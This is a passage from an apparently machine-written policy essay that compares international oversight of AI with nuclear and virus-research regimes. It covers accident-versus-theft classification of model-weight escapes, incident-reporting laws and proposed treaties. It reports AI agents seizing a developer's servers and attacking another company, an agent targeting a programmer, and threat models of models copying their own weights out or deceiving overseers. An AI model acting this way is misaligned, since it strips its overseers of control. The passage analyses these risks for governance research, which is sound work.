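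That reasoning works better for the United States than for smaller countries. Jones measures the effectiveness of spending by what a year's GDP would buy, and finds that if spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount could be zero. Safety research costs much the same whoever pays for it, so a country with a fifth of America's output would be in roughly that position. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so if a British company led the field, Britain's own interests might not justify paying for the safety research.

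Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for a set of actual policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that these would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI. They assume that the policies would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. On that assumption, the policies would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion after heavy discounting, so their benefits would exceed their cost even when only American lives are counted.

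A measure that cost $1 trillion and had the same effect would fail this test, though Shulman and Thornley say it would be worth funding for a group of countries that split the cost. Worldwide, it would save five million lives in expectation, at $200,000 each. The lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for an American life is about 35 times as high. A government acting only in its national interest would therefore fund the cheaper precautions but not expensive ones that would still be a bargain for the world.

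Both works also conclude that governments spend far less than their own citizens' interests would justify. A supporter of national control can fairly reply that the urgent task is to get each government to look after its own people, which requires no treaty. But the underspending also means that a government may have a reason to prevent an accident and still fail to act on it, as the Soviet Union did with its reactors. States have accepted serious risks of their own destruction. Shulman and Thornley think it would be reckless to estimate the chance of nuclear war this century at below 1 per cent, and the countries that keep nuclear weapons would be among the first to suffer.

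There is some evidence that a national government can restrain its AI companies when it wants to. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models. The administration acted without waiting for a treaty, but it used unspecified criteria, so outsiders can't tell how far safety was the motive. Even people who want an international agreement see a use for national rules in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American regulation to reduce existential risk. It came out a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for US support for an international effort.

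Another good argument is that very few states build frontier AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the United States and China the two dominant actors. In the earlier example, two regulators would have a combined 4 per cent chance of error, instead of 18 per cent. The two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's people. If they agreed to count each other's losses, expected world harm would be about five times what a regulator for everyone would leave, instead of 25 times if America counted only its own losses. A deal between two governments would therefore remove most of the excess risk without a world regulator, although the protection of nearly four-fifths of humanity would depend on their interests coinciding with those of the two countries.

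The number of developers may not stay small. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. An agreement between two governments could control the most advanced systems for a while, but it would not stop older systems that are still dangerous from spreading.

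Safety research may also protect other countries without any formal arrangement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that research by one country could make every country's AI safer, which gives each government a reason to share what it finds. This seems right for discoveries that are easy to describe. But Hatz reports that in one study of nuclear safety cooperation, sharing complex technology required close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which better safety could increase the overall risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems.

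A world regulator could make a terrible mistake. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* proposes that authority should sit at the lowest level where it can work effectively, and that institutions should resist single points of failure. A body that approved AI systems for the whole world would be such a point. If it made a disastrous error 5 per cent of the time, the world would be safer with two national regulators that each made one 2 per cent of the time. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) doubt that governments could build an effective global body, given competition between states, the poor condition of existing international institutions and disagreement about priorities. They would rather strengthen the institutions that already exist and coordinate them better.

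Companies can capture national regulators. *AI regulation*, a legal analysis of how companies avoid strict rules, describes how a company can share its gains from avoiding them with the place that allows it. A country that hosts a leading AI company already receives taxes, jobs and prestige from it. Companies could also capture a world regulator, and one office would be easier to lobby than ten, but its inspectors might be harder to win over if they came from countries that receive none of these benefits.

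There are options between a world regulator and no international control. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, governments run most trade policy through a single organisation but divide environmental policy among many.

### Which parts of AI safety to make international

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four factors that give states a reason to regulate together. One is harm that crosses borders, which the home share measures. The others are companies' ability to move somewhere with looser rules (regulatory arbitrage), large differences in governments' ability to regulate, and the need for different countries' rules to work together (interoperability). The comparison with nuclear follows.

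| Factor | Reactor accident | Worldwide AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Sometimes large, but usually weaker with distance | Nearly all of the harm |
| Moving to looser rules | Impossible once the plant exists | Possible, since model weights, staff and rented computing can all move |
| Differences in ability to regulate | Large, especially in the 1990s | Large, because few governments have the experts |
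| Need for compatible rules | Small, since a plant answers to one regulator | Considerable, since one model serves many countries |

The factors overlap. A company is most likely to move to a country that cannot regulate it properly, and the harm then crosses back into the country it left. The factors also show when cooperation would be useful, but not whether states will agree to it. In 1993, most governments opposed an international enforcer, even though dependence on weak regulators was just as much a reason for international reactor inspections then.

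Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine areas of AI policy. They found strong benefits from international work on evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk, overseeing companies that provide computing power, and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the publishers, recommends national rules or at least less international involvement for those four areas.

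This division fits the model well. Biased software in a hospital mostly harms that hospital's patients, so the government responsible for them has a high home share. If a test misses a dangerous ability in a frontier AI model, people anywhere could be harmed. This makes a reasonable case for keeping much of AI regulation national while sharing the parts that bear on worldwide accidents. The result for chips is awkward, because several scholars in Hatz's review treat computing hardware as the closest thing AI has to uranium.

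### Smallpox and risky virus research

If governments decided who should supervise a danger by how much of the harm would fall on their own country, they would place any activity that could cause a worldwide accident under international inspection. Their treatment of dangerous viruses fits this prediction in one case and contradicts it in another.

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it. The last outbreak began in 1978, when the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Over the next few years, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two declared stocks remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

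Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visit the two laboratories that hold the smallpox virus about every two years to check whether it could escape. The WHO must also approve research on the live virus. It cannot shut down either laboratory, but the United States and Russia accept these international safety inspections, and neither has accepted anything similar for its reactors. Routine smallpox vaccination ended decades ago, so an escape could now spread to every country. The home country's share of the harm would therefore be low, and under the model international inspection would be the better arrangement.

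The inspections cover only declared stocks and check safety, not whether anyone is making weapons. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on a US government research campus near Washington. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. Safety inspections of the official collection would not have revealed such production.

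By contrast, national authorities decide whether and how scientists can do research that makes other viruses more dangerous. The WHO publishes voluntary guidance, but no international body inspects the laboratories or licenses their experiments. In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The United States later stopped funding some experiments of this kind for three years, then resumed under new rules.

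The home country's share of the harm here is as low as for smallpox. The Netherlands has about 0.2 per cent of the world's people, so in the model a Dutch regulator that counted only Dutch lives would leave about 450 times as much expected harm as one that counted everyone's. Such an accident may already have happened. In 1977 a strain of flu almost identical to one from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread across the world. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

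*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the risk of biological catastrophe with the benefits of science. It uses forecasts that put each person's yearly risk of dying in such a catastrophe between 0.0021 and 0.0385 per cent, or an average of roughly 170,000 to 3 million deaths a year at today's population. Science as a whole remains worthwhile, since the risk would have to reach 0.16 per cent to cancel out its benefits. But a small number of experiments may account for much of the danger and very little of the benefit, so even a regulator that weighed the effects on people in every country might permit nearly all research and forbid only the riskiest.

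The share of an accident's harm that would fall at home therefore does not predict what governments do. They have left virus research to national regulators for decades despite the worldwide danger, and the lack of international inspection is no evidence that those regulators are good enough. Practical differences seem to explain better why smallpox stocks are inspected internationally and other virus research is not. Only two governments hold declared smallpox stocks, everyone can agree on what smallpox is, and hardly anyone expects to make money from it. Laboratories that can alter viruses exist in many countries, scientists disagree about which experiments are too dangerous, and a successful experiment can make a scientist's career.

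Frontier AI, like smallpox stocks, is concentrated in a few places, at least for now. In most other respects it is closer to virus research, with even larger rewards for going ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little by letting others inspect their smallpox freezers, but the companies and governments that lead in AI expect to lose a great deal if an inspector slows them down.

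## When an AI system escapes: accident, theft or both

Eight kilograms of plutonium can leave a store only if someone deliberately carries them out, whereas a reactor core can melt without anyone wanting it to. Officials can therefore usually tell diversion from an accident by asking whether someone meant it to happen.

That question is much less useful for AI because a model, unlike uranium, can act. If a misaligned model copied its own weights to computers outside the company, the weights would have left without any person deciding to move them. Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, non-state bodies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology is developing fast and unpredictably. The list omits a model's ability to act, which is the difference that matters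 here.

### Four cases

Two facts are enough to sort most cases: whether a person meant the weights to leave, and whether the developer still controls every copy.

| Case | Did a person mean the weights to leave? | Does the developer control every copy? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model behaves dangerously inside its developer's systems | No, and they stay | Yes | Accident |
| A foreign state steals the weights | Yes, the thief | No | Theft |
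| A developer publishes the weights and later finds them dangerous | Yes, the developer | No | Mistaken decision, with the reach of a theft |
| A misaligned model copies itself out | No | No | Accident by intent, diversion by result |

In 2026, AI agents gained control of some of OpenAI's servers. This was dangerous, but nobody at the company wanted it and it happened inside the company's own systems, so a national regulator could deal with such a fault in the usual way, by inspecting the company and ordering repairs.

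*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, objects to calling such models "rogue", because the word shifts blame away from the people who switched off the safeguards or failed to isolate the test. On this view even an escape would be an ordinary industrial accident. The paper is probably right about who is to blame, but its view is less helpful to the people who have to stop the model, because a capable model, unlike a radioactive leak, might react to their attempts to contain it.

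Theft is a clearer case, because the thief has a purpose and the developer is the victim. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that theft is worse than misuse inside the company because the developer has no control over the stolen model. The thief can train away its safety measures, use it to speed up AI research or misuse it on a large scale.

A theft of weights would also be harder to notice than a theft of plutonium. If a thief took eight kilograms of plutonium, the next stocktaking might reveal the loss, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so developers have to keep track of copies instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers, whose measures include a secure register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and alerts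 when somebody copies them to a device the company does not manage.

Nuclear safeguards check whether a state misuses material that it has itself declared, so theft by a foreign state is not diversion in the nuclear sense. The nearest AI equivalent would be a government secretly adapting its own companies' civilian models for weapons. Protecting material from theft is a separate field, nuclear security, which governments have left mostly to each state. Calling the theft of model weights diversion therefore does not show that it should be an international matter.

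Published weights are the oddest of the four cases, because nobody has stolen anything and the release went as planned, but the developer misjudged what the model could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks of published weights spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the developer cannot recall it as a carmaker would recall faulty cars.

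Releasing model weights under a permissive licence is partly comparable to Canada supplying a research reactor to India, but India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, while someone who downloads the weights has usually promised very little.

This case can also fall outside the reporting rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in its July text: theft of or unauthorised access to weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls. If a developer finds a danger in weights it published on purpose, there has been no unauthorised access, and the model may not have caused harm yet. The bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control", so whether the developer has lost control of the model is open to interpretation.

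When an AI model copies itself out of its developer's systems, the escape can be seen as both an accident and a diversion. The developer intended to keep the weights in place, and its training or security failed by accident, much as a valve might. But the result is a diversion, because the weights are now somewhere unknown, serving a purpose the developer did not approve. The nuclear definition of diversion covers material taken for unknown purposes, so it would fit almost exactly if it did not assume that a person took the material.

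People who write about AI security have mostly classified escapes by their result. The EU code uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", whether an outsider or the model itself removes the weights. Its definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies, AI models and accidental leaks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats theft, self-copying and scheming (deception by a model in pursuit of its own goals) as routes to the same danger. That danger is an agent that gathers money and computing power outside its developer's control.

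Real events could also mix the categories. A spy might talk an employee into relaxing the controls on a model that then copied itself, or a stolen model might escape from the thief. *We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026) quotes the OpenAI executive Dean Ball, who has met people, some well funded, who intend to release swarms of agents that no human owns. If they used published weights, the release would be neither a theft nor an accident, but the world would face the same problem as after an escape.

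### One authority for accidents and another for theft

Suppose a developer finds that about a terabyte of data left its network over the weekend. A spy may have stolen it, an employee may have misconfigured a backup, or a model may have copied itself. If companies must report accidents to a safety regulator and thefts to a security service, the developer has to name a cause before it knows what happened. It will be tempted to report a theft, because that makes it the victim rather than the culprit.

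A wrong guess would do harm either way. A security service that mistook an accident for a theft would probably keep the case secret to protect its investigation, so other developers with similar models would not learn what theirs might do. A safety regulator that wrongly blamed the model might have the company retrain it while the spy still had a way in. Such confusion can last for days, as it did before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

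The nuclear boundary would make this worse by treating theft by a state as an international matter and accidents as a national one. The national regulator could give orders to the developer but not to a cloud company abroad running the copy. An international body might have to wait for proof that a person had stolen the weights. Armed forces and security services might hesitate too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that defence planners traditionally prepare for human opponents, and calls the lack of planning for a self-directed AI system a blind spot.

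*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents by what the AI system is doing. Loss of control is accidental when, for example, many systems compete for resources too quickly for anyone to step in, and adversarial when a system intentionally works against the people overseeing it. The paper recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries. A model that copied itself out would count as an adversary, even if no person intended harm. Sorting incidents this way seems more useful to responders, who need to know whether the system will resist them, but it does not settle who should be held responsible for the escape.

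Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem by giving developers one place to report, so a developer can report an incident before working out its cause. Under the EU code, a developer tells the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report all four kinds of incident to the same Commerce Department official within 72 hours. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to call law enforcement within 24 hours. California has made its Office of Emergency Services responsible for such reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

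These rules are better at avoiding disputes than at catching a copy. Weights can leave within hours, so a report on the fifth day would mainly help investigators. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a larger gap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that the removal of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A thief could steal a model and keep it quietly for a year without triggering that provision. The federal bill is stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that three of its four triggers require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

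### Sabotage and attacks on reactors

Nuclear law also has cases that are hard to classify. Sabotage of a reactor is deliberate but results in an accident, whereas an AI escape results in a theft that nobody intended. In one case of sabotage, in August 2014, somebody drained the oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, which damaged the turbine and kept the reactor shut for more than four months. No radiation escaped, and prosecutors have never publicly identified the culprit.

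Nuclear security includes preventing sabotage as well as theft. Castelli and Alkış (2026), in *Four Years of Nuclear Piracy*, note that the IAEA's founding statute does not explicitly mention nuclear security. Governments paid it much more attention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A treaty amendment in force since 2016 requires its members to protect their nuclear plants and make sabotage a crime, but the protection is still up to each state.

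Under the nuclear liability treaties, a plant's operator must compensate the victims of sabotage, whether it counts as an accident or an attack. The saboteur still faces prosecution. One of the few exceptions is damage that results directly from war or insurrection. A similar rule for AI could make the developer pay for the harm an escaped model did, whether a thief or the model itself had moved the weights. Victims would not have to wait for investigators to find out which it was, and the developer would have the same financial reason to guard against both.

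Under the law of war, the attacker is responsible for an armed attack on a reactor. *Peace Negotiations and Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that this law prohibits attacks on nuclear plants that risk harming civilians. The main rule, Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, has an exception for a power station that directly supports military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

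Article 56 deals with attacks, and Castelli and Alkış argue that it gives little guidance on a long occupation like Russia's at the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine. The plant's six reactors generate no power but need electricity to keep their fuel cool. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost outside power for the 28th time in the war and switched to diesel generators. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), a ceasefire for repairs began on 5 December. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that each side routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant. If the generators failed and the fuel melted, the accident would be of a kind familiar to engineers, but lawyers would argue over whether an attack, the occupation or poor maintenance had caused it.

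Ukraine's and Russia's nuclear regulators both claim authority over the Zaporizhzhia plant. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine says that only the Ukrainian regulator has that authority and that a licence its Russian counterpart announced in December 2025 is void. Russia's regulator has also issued a 25-year licence for the plant's spent fuel store. In World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues licence for Zaporizhzhia dry storage facility*, the plant's current operators say that Ukrainian permits from before 30 September 2022 remain valid until Russian licences replace them. The law of occupation makes Russia responsible for public safety while it holds the area, but does not give it sovereignty. Ukraine therefore keeps the right to regulate the plant, although its inspectors cannot freely enter it.

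Castelli and Alkış call this a legal paradox, because the rules leave security to the host state and two governments claim to be that state. The IAEA has partly filled the gap by improvising. It has kept a team at the plant since September 2022, and its Director General has set out seven conditions that cover both safety and security. Its Board has repeatedly demanded that Russia withdraw but cannot enforce this. The local ceasefires have achieved more, and the IAEA can arrange one without settling who cut the power line or why.

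### How much the blurred cases matter

A defender of separate systems can reply that governments have faced sabotage for decades without merging their safety and safeguards inspectors. Most incidents at AI companies will clearly be either accidents or thefts of weights, so specialists in each will still be useful despite a few awkward cases.

The reply is right about the number of cases, since no developer has yet reported such an escape, but it is weaker when we consider the harm at stake. Sabotage can cause much the same radioactive release as an accident, so a country that has prepared for a meltdown has prepared for most of the effects of sabotage. The division works worst for a model that copies itself out, because that could start an irreversible loss of control.

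Distinguishing accident from theft is still useful for prevention, because keeping spies out takes background checks and counter-intelligence, whereas making a model less inclined to escape takes changes to its training. Some precautions serve both purposes. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers, and the EU code puts sabotage and self-copying by models under the same heading as threats from employees. But a company may find it much harder to stop using the models that write its software and monitor its network than to dismiss an employee it distrusts.

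In the first hours after an escape, separating accidents from thefts does more harm than good. Somebody has to find the copies, shut down the computers running them and warn other companies, regardless of who or what moved the weights. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement already requires a state to send the IAEA a special report when an unusual incident suggests that it may have lost more than a set amount of nuclear material. The state does not first have to establish whether the cause was theft, a spill or a bookkeeping error. For model weights, the loss of even one copy would have to require a report, since anyone who has one can make more.

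## International duties proposed for AI safety

A rule that developers must report any missing copy of their model weights would barely limit a national regulator's authority, since the regulator could still license, inspect and stop developers as it saw fit. Other proposals would limit that authority more, and the most ambitious would bar every government from permitting the most dangerous development. The main proposals are listed below, starting with those that limit national regulators least.

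| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it act before irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning other countries | An escape, help with a weapon, or severe harm across borders | Usually the developer, then its government | Only if somebody notices in time |
| A treaty ready for a crisis | A crisis that crosses an agreed line | Governments, during the crisis | Not if the first crisis is irreversible |
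| Certifying countries | A country's failure to meet common standards | An international organisation | Yes, if the national regulator does its job |
| A power to pause development | A large training run that fails an audit | A network of safety institutes | Yes, if the audit finds the danger |
| A ban | A training run above a fixed limit | Governments, in advance | Yes, unless somebody trains in secret |

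### When to warn other countries

The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents leaves the government concerned to judge whether a release matters abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, try to make the equivalent judgement for AI less arbitrary. They propose eight criteria, which amount to these questions, asked in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that?
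2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they should count together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
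6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. If the harm was narrowly avoided, did the incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident triggers an international response, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Otherwise, an incident generally has to be severe and have spread across borders to trigger one. Near misses and less severe cross-border incidents lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. The third question is based on a World Health Organization rule that requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

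The nuclear treaty is stricter in one respect, because it applies as soon as a release is likely. An AI rule modelled on it would require a warning when a model had disabled its monitors and seemed about to copy itself out of its developer's systems.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries | International response |
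| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | International response |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | International response |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news produced with AI | International response |
| A pro-Russian network of over 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | International response |
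| A platform for AI agents exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | None |
| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | None |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | None |

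The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They were harder to apply to the Grok images and the ChatGPT users. Both cases reached the third level in several categories of harm but the fourth in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. Both led to a response only because the team assessed many small harms as one, and other assessors might have decided differently. The one case of lost control, in which an agent targeted a programmer, led only to an alert, even though nobody had identified the model or the person running it.

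The same people wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the test is better evidence of which questions are hard to answer than of how often the answers are right. The order of the questions may also cause problems. If a spy steals model weights, the AI did not cause the theft, so an official who took the first question literally would never reach the third.

A more basic limit is that no trigger works until somebody knows it has been met. In the break-ins of July 2026, which were not among the ten cases, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack arguably met the third criterion, but for a week OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own.

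Gomez and colleagues also used the criteria to look for gaps in the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. The most important gap for irreversible accidents is that most of the legal triggers apply only after harm has occurred. California's law, like New York's, counts the removal of model weights as a critical incident only once it has caused harm. The developer can detect the removal but usually cannot tell what happens to the weights afterwards. By the time somebody links the harm to the removal, it may be too late to find the copies.

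The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss a large harm made up of many small ones. Some of their thresholds are hard to apply. An EU developer may have to decide quickly whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's threshold for catastrophic harm is clear but very high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. EU rules for banks use more practical measures, such as whether a computer failure affects over 100,000 clients or lasts more than a day.

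The last gap concerns continuous harms, such as a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. Treating such a harm as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but nobody would respond if it were left out. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal rises in the harm, the way banks watch for a jump in fraud losses. This would need a reliable baseline, and developers hold most of the data.

Secrecy is the strongest objection to relying on warnings, because developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore recommend working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident. In 1986 Swedish radiation detectors revealed the Chernobyl accident within three days, while the Soviet government was still silent. Victims of an AI break-in can sometimes reveal it too,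 as Hugging Face did, but others notice nothing, and when a model misbehaves only inside its developer's systems, there is no outside victim.

One proposal is to make reporting compulsory and, as in aviation, to investigate near misses without assigning blame. No binding AI rules yet require developers to report near misses.

### Treaties ready before a crisis

Binding cooperation on frontier AI is close to impossible for now, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis might change both positions, so the paper recommends that governments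 prepare the agreements they would want to sign afterwards.

Under the proposal, governments would settle the main obligations, wording and means of enforcement for AI in advance, keeping some parts interchangeable to suit different crises. They would also agree on red lines that would trigger particular measures if crossed, such as compulsory threat reports after someone used AI to design a biological weapon. The precedent is a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016.

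The national regulator would lose no authority before a crisis and might gain some, because Wilkinson and colleagues want each country to adopt emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. These powers would let a government demand data from a developer or temporarily restrict the developer's systems. National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in a crisis, and their experts would form teams that could work across borders.

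The response to Chernobyl gives this plan some support. The IAEA's existing guidelines on reporting accidents probably helped governments agree so quickly on a binding duty to warn. But preparation did not help where governments disagreed, and the safety convention that IAEA staff had long wanted did not provide for inspectors.

A crisis does not always produce cooperation, either. Wilkinson and colleagues describe COVID-19 as a failure of cooperation, because governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting agreement if the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers equally, the experts are trusted, and suitable institutions already exist. The incidents of July 2026 did little harm to anyone, let alone equal harm to America and China. But Chernobyl did not harm the major powers equally and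 still led to two treaties, so that condition may be stricter than necessary.

The plan's main weakness is its assumption that the world will survive the first crisis well enough to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before a crisis. The parts that could prevent an irreversible accident are the ones that work without a treaty, particularly the emergency powers and shutdown mechanisms built into AI systems.

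A government could abuse automatic emergency powers by declaring that a red line had been crossed in order to take over a company or silence a critic. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that courts should limit these powers and governments should have to disclose how they use them. This reply is reasonable for a temporary order to switch off a model, which a court can review the following week, but less so when a government keeps a company's data.

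### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written in the months before the first global summit on AI safety, is one of the most detailed plans for common standards. It proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's oversight met an agreed minimum. The organization would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

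The plan has a clever answer to the usual problem that every country would rather leave enforcement to others. A country might have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments normally need to act together to enforce such rules, but with this requirement they would need to act together to avoid enforcing them.

Trager and colleagues drew on existing organisations for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering when they proposed a new one for AI. They deliberately chose not to follow the model of the IAEA, which sends its own inspectors to nuclear plants. Countries with leading AI companies would worry less about losing secrets if only their own regulator dealt with those companies, and a national regulator could respond quickly to a violation. The new organisation could offer to monitor companies for countries without enough experts.

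National standards would apply before any accident, but withdrawing a country's certificate is a slow remedy. It would not stop a dangerous training run that a certified regulator had just approved. The benefit of a second check also depends on how independent it is. If the organisation only read a country's laws and counted its inspectors, its check would be much like the one in Vienna, where delegates review one another's nuclear reports. If it tested some of the models itself, it would be far more likely to catch the regulator's mistakes, but it would need access to company secrets, which the plan was meant to avoid.

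Conditional trade would give the organisation the kind of influence that the EU had over old reactors in countries hoping to join, but did not have over those in Russia. The United States and China could resist such pressure even more easily than Russia, because countries that refused goods made with American or Chinese AI would lose a large part of their trade. Certification would probably work well on countries that are catching up in AI but badly on the two that lead. The plan also leaves out military AI, as nuclear safety treaties leave out weapons.

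A narrower proposal is an international body that would check only whether developers keep model weights and chips secure, leaving accidents to national regulators.

### A power to pause development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added one of their own. Under their proposed treaty, anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to accept audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable, even if a national regulator had approved the project. National regulators could still stop projects themselves.

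The amount of computing used in training, usually measured in arithmetic operations, is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins and only a few companies supply the chips. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a Biden order that is no longer in force required reports above 10^26. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25, a 10,000-fold range.

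A fixed threshold soon goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer can reach that ability with an eighth of the computing and may no longer need an audit. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers think every couple of months would be better. Ordinary treaty amendments can take a decade, so governments would have to let a smaller body change the threshold, which would give that body a good deal of power over the industry.

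The audits are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how to test a model thoroughly. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In November 2026 it still described "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

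If tests are inconclusive, much depends on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, wants tests whose results would convince governments that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaties on AI, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Reactor operators already have to do this to get a licence. Engineers know how to write a safety case for a reactor, but if developers cannot yet write a convincing one for a frontier model, the same rule would halt frontier development.

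A network that can pause any project could also make mistakes or abuse its power. The voting rule affects how likely each is. Suppose five institutes examine a project and make independent errors, each missing a real danger 20 per cent of the time and wrongly objecting to a safe project 10 per cent of the time.

| Rule for pausing | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of pausing a safe project |
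|---|---|---|
| Any one institute can pause | 0.03% | 41% |
| Three of the five must agree | 5.8% | 0.9% |

If the danger is irreversible, the first rule looks better, because missing the danger could be catastrophic, while a mistaken pause would only delay work by some months. But the rule would also let a single government use its institute to hold back a rival's companies. A possible compromise is to let any one institute impose a short pause and require a majority to extend it. The institutes would share many of the same tests, so they would miss some of the same dangers, and the table therefore overstates how likely either rule is to catch a danger.

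The network would need China as a member. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. With only those members, the network could pause the leading American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and no American government is likely to agree to that.

### An international ban

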